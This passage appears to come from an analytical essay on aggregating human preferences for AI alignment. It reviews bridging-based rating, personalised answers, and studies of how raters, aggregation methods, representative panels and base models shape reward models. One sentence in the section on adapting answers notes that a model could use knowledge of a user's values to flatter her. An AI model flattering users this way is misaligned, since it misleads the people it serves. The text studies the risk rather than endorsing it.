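Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, takes a different approach to a divided public. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A note can't succeed just by collecting many favourable ratings. In its basic form, the system predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

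where μ is the overall average and *i*ᵤ is how generous the user is. The term *f*ᵤ places the user on the main line of disagreement, and *f*ₙ does the same for the note. Their product is high when the user and the note lean the same way, so it accounts for approval that comes from shared politics. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, measures the note's appeal across camps, and the system shows notes for which it is high. Nobody has to label users as left or right, because the system infers their positions from their ratings.

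A developer could use *i*ₙ as the reward for an answer. In the care-home example, the duty answer's support comes from one camp, so the product term would account for most of it. The balancing answer is the first choice of one camp and the second choice of the other, so it should earn the highest reward. The rule treats approval from people who usually disagree as better evidence than approval from people who usually agree. It needs many ratings from each person on overlapping sets of answers, but users of a site such as Arena cast fewer than three votes each on average.

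Anthropic's public constitution used a related rule, which produced many broadly supported ideas but excluded the statements on individual liberty and the common good. Requiring support from both camps therefore works well when an acceptable compromise exists, but offers little guidance when there is none.

The rule can also reject an accurate answer because one camp dislikes it. If half the raters refused to believe that falls are a serious danger at eighty-four, an answer that mentioned the danger could lose to one that didn't. A formula that measures disagreement along a single line also doesn't account for people scattered along that line, as care-home residents probably are.

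### Leaving the disagreement in place

A developer can keep several answers instead of choosing one for everybody. Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting rules that pick several winners, which the model could present as a short list of typical answers. Halpern and colleagues describe training several reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters, then letting the language model draw on one of them at random. Random selection could make a model's poems more varied, but it would be a poor way to advise the daughter, because another woman with the same problem might get the opposite advice without either of them knowing.

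A list suits her better, but it isn't neutral. It closely resembles the balancing answer, which 51 of the raters liked less than the duty answer. Someone who believes a daughter has a duty to keep her mother at home may think a model has already taken a side by presenting this as one of three options. Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone, and Conitzer and colleagues mention a government that wants a single system for all its citizens.

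The model could also adapt its answer to the user. In the example with 60 and 40 people, giving A to the first group and B to the second produces 180 units of benefit, compared with 120 from the best single answer. PRISM found that Americans would choose its most popular model only 45% of the time. This finding has encouraged interest in adapting answers, though it is weak evidence about values. Brodkey and colleagues note that chatbots with user accounts already store custom instructions and memories that could show which group a person belongs to.

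Halpern and colleagues warn that such adaptation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs, and some researchers want to limit it. Conitzer and colleagues worry that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and conflict with one another. A model could also use information about a user's values to flatter her, a risk that thumbs-up ratings already create.

The 180 units also cover only the people who ask the questions. If the daughter's past conversations suggest that she puts her career first, a model adapted to her will lean towards the own-life answer. It will have no such information about her mother, who may never have used a chatbot and is the one who would have to move.

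## What the choice of raters does to the trained model

Combining the same raters' judgements differently can produce a different winner. To measure the effect of the raters themselves, a researcher has to train models on different people's judgements while keeping everything else the same. PRISM's sampling experiment doesn't measure this, because its groups chose among finished models and nobody trained a new one.

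### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people on Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

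Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. The 18% is a difference in odds, though the paper describes it as men finding the answers 18% less toxic. If women call an answer toxic half the time, men will call it toxic about 45% of the time. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'. Toxicity ratings did not differ detectably by politics or race.

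The researchers then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model once on women's toxicity ratings and once on an equal number of men's. They did the same with emotional awareness ratings from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. Training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. Liberals' ratings led to emotional awareness scores 4.9 points higher than conservatives' ratings did, and White participants' ratings led to scores 4.6 points higher than Black participants' ratings did.

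The choice of raters changed the models, but these figures don't show which group's model was better. Black participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. They may have given high ratings to answers that GPT-4o-mini would score low. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, but Black raters might still have found the model trained on their own ratings more emotionally aware. To find out, the researchers would have needed people from each group to rate both models.

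The differences may also be less certain than their p-values (0.010 or lower) suggest. All seven models learned from the same pairs of datasets, so they are not seven independent tests. The study had 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 emotional awareness ratings. If a few of them had unusual tastes, every model could have learned them. Training models on random halves of a single group's ratings would show how large a difference arises by chance.

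Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the ratings and trained the models, so the effect of gender can be compared with the effects of those choices. Training on all the toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training.

| What the researchers changed | Further reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 points |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-point ratings | 4.4 points |
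| Every rating instead of a majority vote | 8.4 points |
| DPO instead of GRPO, another training method | 13.9 points |
| Every rating instead of only unanimous ones | 20.3 points |

The researchers made the two-point ratings from the five-point ones by merging categories and dropping neutral answers. The comparison therefore shows what a developer loses by discarding detail, not how people would answer a yes-or-no question.

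In the two comparisons that involve disagreement, the amount of data also varies. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, so a dataset of unanimous verdicts covers only about 260 of them. That alone might explain why it had so little effect on the models. But the amount of data can't explain everything, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer, and it reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, almost as much as keeping all 5,475 ratings did. A majority vote reduced it by only 15.8 points. One dissenting rater changes an average but usually doesn't change a majority verdict, so the dissenting ratings probably contained useful information.

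A method can reduce toxicity more without capturing raters' views more accurately. If the raters had enjoyed crude jokes, a method that captured their views well might have reduced toxicity less.

### A panel that matches the census

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) asked whether a representative group of raters produces a model closer to the public's values. They used a method for selecting citizens' assemblies, in which a computer draws a panel by lottery from all those that meet a set of quotas. From the 1,394 people with usable ratings in PRISM, they drew 145 who roughly matched American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, though only 56 of them had taken part from the United States.

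They used DPO to train Llama models of three sizes on four versions of the data: everyone's comparisons, the panel's comparisons, PRISM's own representative American sample, and everyone's comparisons weighted by each rater's chance of selection for the panel. GPT-5.2 then wrote 3,000 questions based on the 75 principles that Anthropic had gathered from the American public, and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the principles. With the largest Llama model, the version trained on everyone's comparisons lost to the panel's version 61.8% of the time, but to the weighted version only 52.0% of the time.

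The small gain from weighting is a reason to doubt that representativeness explains the panel's success. Let *L*ᵢ be the average loss on rater *i*'s comparisons and πᵢ the chance that the lottery selects her. Averaged over all the panels that the lottery might draw, the loss for a panel of *k* people is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{panel}}\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

which is exactly the loss that the weighted version minimises. The two methods therefore give each kind of person the same influence on average. A single panel can differ from the average panel, and the training could still turn out differently, but if the mix of people were responsible for the improvement, weighting should have captured much more of it.

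Repetition may explain more. Every model received the same number of training updates, enough for two passes through the full set of 57,750 comparisons. The panel supplied only 5,737, so its model was trained on each one about 20 times. PRISM's American sample supplied 9,541, and its model, which came second, was trained on each one about 12 times. Sana and colleagues retrained these two models with fewer updates, so that their internal weights changed no more than the other models' did, and the order stayed the same. But the panel's model was still trained on each comparison about 12 times. The study doesn't report results for a model trained in the same way on comparisons from a random panel of 145 people, which would show how much of the advantage comes from the quotas.

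The principles are also a poor test for contested values because Anthropic's threshold had excluded divisive statements. The study shows that training on different subsets of PRISM's raters can change a model, but it doesn't show that a representative panel makes the model more representative.

### Whose opinions reward models match

Another approach is to take finished reward models and compare their scores with the opinions of different groups. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven open models, mostly with survey questions from the Pew Research Center and the conversations in PRISM. Elle gave each reward model a question together with one possible answer at a time, then turned the scores into proportions:

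$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{\sum_b e^{r(q,b)}}$$

Here *r(q, a)* is the score for answer *a* to question *q*, and the sum covers all the available answers. The formula treats the reward model like a population in which a share *P* of people chooses each answer. To compare it with a real group, Elle measured the distance between the two sets of proportions, divided it by the largest possible distance, and subtracted the result from 1. A match of 1 means the proportions are identical.

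On PRISM, the reward models' overall match with respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, and it varied more across reward models than across demographic groups. The figure also depends on how far apart a model's scores are, so these results alone don't show that the model at 0.930 shares people's opinions and the one at 0.732 doesn't.

Suppose 70% of people choose the duty answer over the own-life answer, and three reward models score the pair. With two options, a simple measure of how well each model matches people is 1 minus the difference between the share it gives the duty answer and 70%.

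| Reward model | Score gap in favour of duty | Share for duty | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favours duty | 5 | 99% | 0.71 |
| Barely favours duty | 0.1 | 52% | 0.82 |
| Barely favours own life | −0.1 | 48% | 0.78 |

The third model ranks the answer that most people rejected higher, but its match is better than the first model's. A high match may therefore mean only that a model scores the answers almost equally.

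Elle's more striking result is that groups that matched one model relatively well on the Pew questions tended to match the other models relatively well too. When groups were ranked by how well they matched each model, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. The order was most consistent for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and least consistent for ethnicity (0.30) and American citizenship (0.05). People from the American South and people with less formal education matched best. People with more extreme political views and some religious groups matched poorly.

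Some of this pattern could also arise because the reward models are nearly indifferent between answers. A model that splits every two-way question evenly would have a match of 0.95 with a group that divides 55/45 and 0.60 with a group that divides 90/10, whichever side the groups take. Several nearly indifferent models would therefore rank groups in the same order without sharing any opinions, and the groups with the most lopsided splits would come last. Running the same analysis on a model that gives every answer an equal score would test this. If the order of the groups barely changed, the audit would be weak evidence of whose opinions the models reward.

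The models differed more on tests of stereotypes. In one test, each question offers three answers, including one that fits a stereotype and one that says the answer is unknown. Two of the models tended to favour the stereotyped answer, and two others tended to favour "unknown".

Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a description of a person to the prompt, telling the model to answer as a member of a group, or including a question about the person's background with its answer. None of these reliably brought the scores closer to the group's opinions, and most models matched the target group better without them. Adding "answer as a resident" to a reward model's prompt would therefore probably do little to help it represent care-home residents.

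All seven reward models date from 2023, and Elle tested them in 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found evidence of demographic bias in a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. When only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt was changed, the model systematically gave the same answer a higher score if the prompt mentioned a White person or a man.

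If that bonus were the same for every answer to a prompt, it would not change which answer scores highest. But in the same experiment, the reward model also favoured answers written for the version of the prompt it was given, so training would reward a language model for treating the two versions differently.

Neither audit can identify the source of a bias. If a reward model's scores match the opinions of low-income people, its raters may have had low incomes, but the match could also come from the rating instructions, the answers that raters saw or the base model's training text. One of Elle's seven models, Starling, came from a project that trained on AI feedback, so human raters can't be the direct cause of its match with any group.

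### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually make a reward model by training a base model further on comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the base model remains after this training.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these reward models on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

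For the new study, the researchers took ten highly ranked reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They had the models score words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad concerns, agency and communion. Agency covers pursuing one's own goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "friends" and "love".

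When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models were not simply favouring familiar words. The differences were moderate, with a Cohen's *d* between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks followed two bell curves of equal width, a random draw from the higher curve would exceed one from the lower curve about 61% of the time. Communion words were common near the top for both families, taking an average of 5 of the top ten places for the Gemma-based models and 3.67 for the Llama-based ones. Agency words took none of the top ten for the Gemma-based models and an average of 2.33 for the Llama-based ones.

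A similar test used words for the moral foundations. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. However, the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction when the question was about the worst thing. A model that ranks "loyalty" highly as both the best and the worst thing may just give the word a high probability whichever question is asked, so only the result for care is convincing.

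The ten models came from several developers and may differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues also looked at the language models themselves. Llama and Gemma differed in the same way in how likely they were to produce agency and communion words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

They also worked out what reward would turn one model into the other. RLHF raises the probability of high-scoring answers, so a word that Llama produces more often than Gemma is one that this imaginary reward favours. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the reward, but it can be enormous for nonsense that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by how often the models use the word:

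$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where *p* is Gemma's probability for the word and *q* is Llama's. A word with probabilities of 10% and 40% scores about 0.35. A fragment with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion scores almost zero, although its ratio is far larger. Across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, "Freedom" always scored higher than "Love", and the gap tended to grow with the size of the models.

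### How much data it takes to overcome the base model

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They started from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model and used the same preference data, training method and settings for both. One pair of reward models was trained on Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. Others were trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset. The researchers then tested the reward models with the question about the greatest thing ever.

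With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and remained at the end. Both models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "decision" lower. Training on the comparisons changed what both models rewarded, but the remaining difference could only have come from the base models.

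More data reduced the difference, and the source of the data mattered little. Christian and colleagues estimate that overcoming the gap between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more, but this isn't a general threshold. A reward model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and still differed from the Llama-based one after 106,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000. That team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

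These quantities are large compared with the datasets that record who the raters were. Ali and colleagues had 5,475 toxicity ratings, and Sana and colleagues' panel had 5,737 comparisons. A developer who recruits a few hundred people and trains a reward model on their judgements may therefore get a model whose values still depend considerably on its base model. But the 100,000 comparisons in these runs covered many subjects. A few thousand comparisons about family care might change how a model answers the daughter much more efficiently, but the runs didn't test this.

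Results for single words also may not hold for advice. Earlier experiments with answers of several words gave similar results, but a reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" won't necessarily score the own-life answer above the duty answer. A developer could test this in an afternoon by scoring the three care-home answers with two reward models built on different base models and trained on the same comparisons. If the two reward models gave their highest scores to different answers, the raters could not be the reason.

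### Separating the causes

The base model clearly matters, but these studies don't show that it matters more than the raters. Christian and colleagues measured word ranks and didn't vary the raters, while Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness. A difference of 0.4 standard deviations in one measure can't be compared with a difference of 4 percentage points in another.

Directly comparing the effect of the raters with the effect of the base model requires an experiment that varies both. Suppose a developer trains four reward models, using two base models and two groups of raters, and records how far each one scores the own-life answer above the duty answer. With the first group of raters, the gap is 0.9 on Llama and 0.3 on Gemma. With the second group, it is 0.5 on Llama and −0.1 on Gemma. Changing the raters then moves the gap by 0.4, and changing the base model moves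 it by 0.6. Only one of the four models scores the duty answer higher, and a study that varied only the raters, on Llama, would have found that changing them does not change which answer scores higher. Ali and colleagues trained on seven models, but they pooled the results to estimate the effect of the raters, so they did not make this comparison.

Instructions need a similar test, in which a developer holds the candidate answers fixed and changes only the standard for judging them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a test that varies the weights on the items of a scoring rubric, uses the resulting scores to select answers for training, and measures the political lean of three trained models on questions about 25 topics. Anthropic ran an earlier test of this kind when it compared its public and standard constitutions.

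| Possible source of bias | Test that isolates it | What researchers have shown so far |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Train on equal amounts of data from different groups, with random groups as a control | Ali and colleagues found differences of 3.5 to 4.9 points by gender, politics and race, without random groups. Sana and colleagues found a larger advantage for a representative panel, but its smaller dataset may explain it. |
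| Instructions | Apply different standards to the same answers | Anthropic's public constitution led to less bias on a test of stereotypes than its standard one. The two also differed in length and wording. |
| Candidate responses | Let the same rater choose from narrow and varied sets of answers | An AI judge that always favoured one value, such as tradition, changed the model reliably only when the answers were deliberately varied. |
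| Aggregation | Combine the same ratings in different ways | Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity by 22.9 points with averages and 15.8 with majority votes. In theory, standard training follows Borda count, and taking majority votes first can change the winner. |
| Base model | Train different base models on the same comparisons | Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma passed on different values. Overcoming this took about 100,000 comparisons, and the difference between Llama and Qwen remained even then. |
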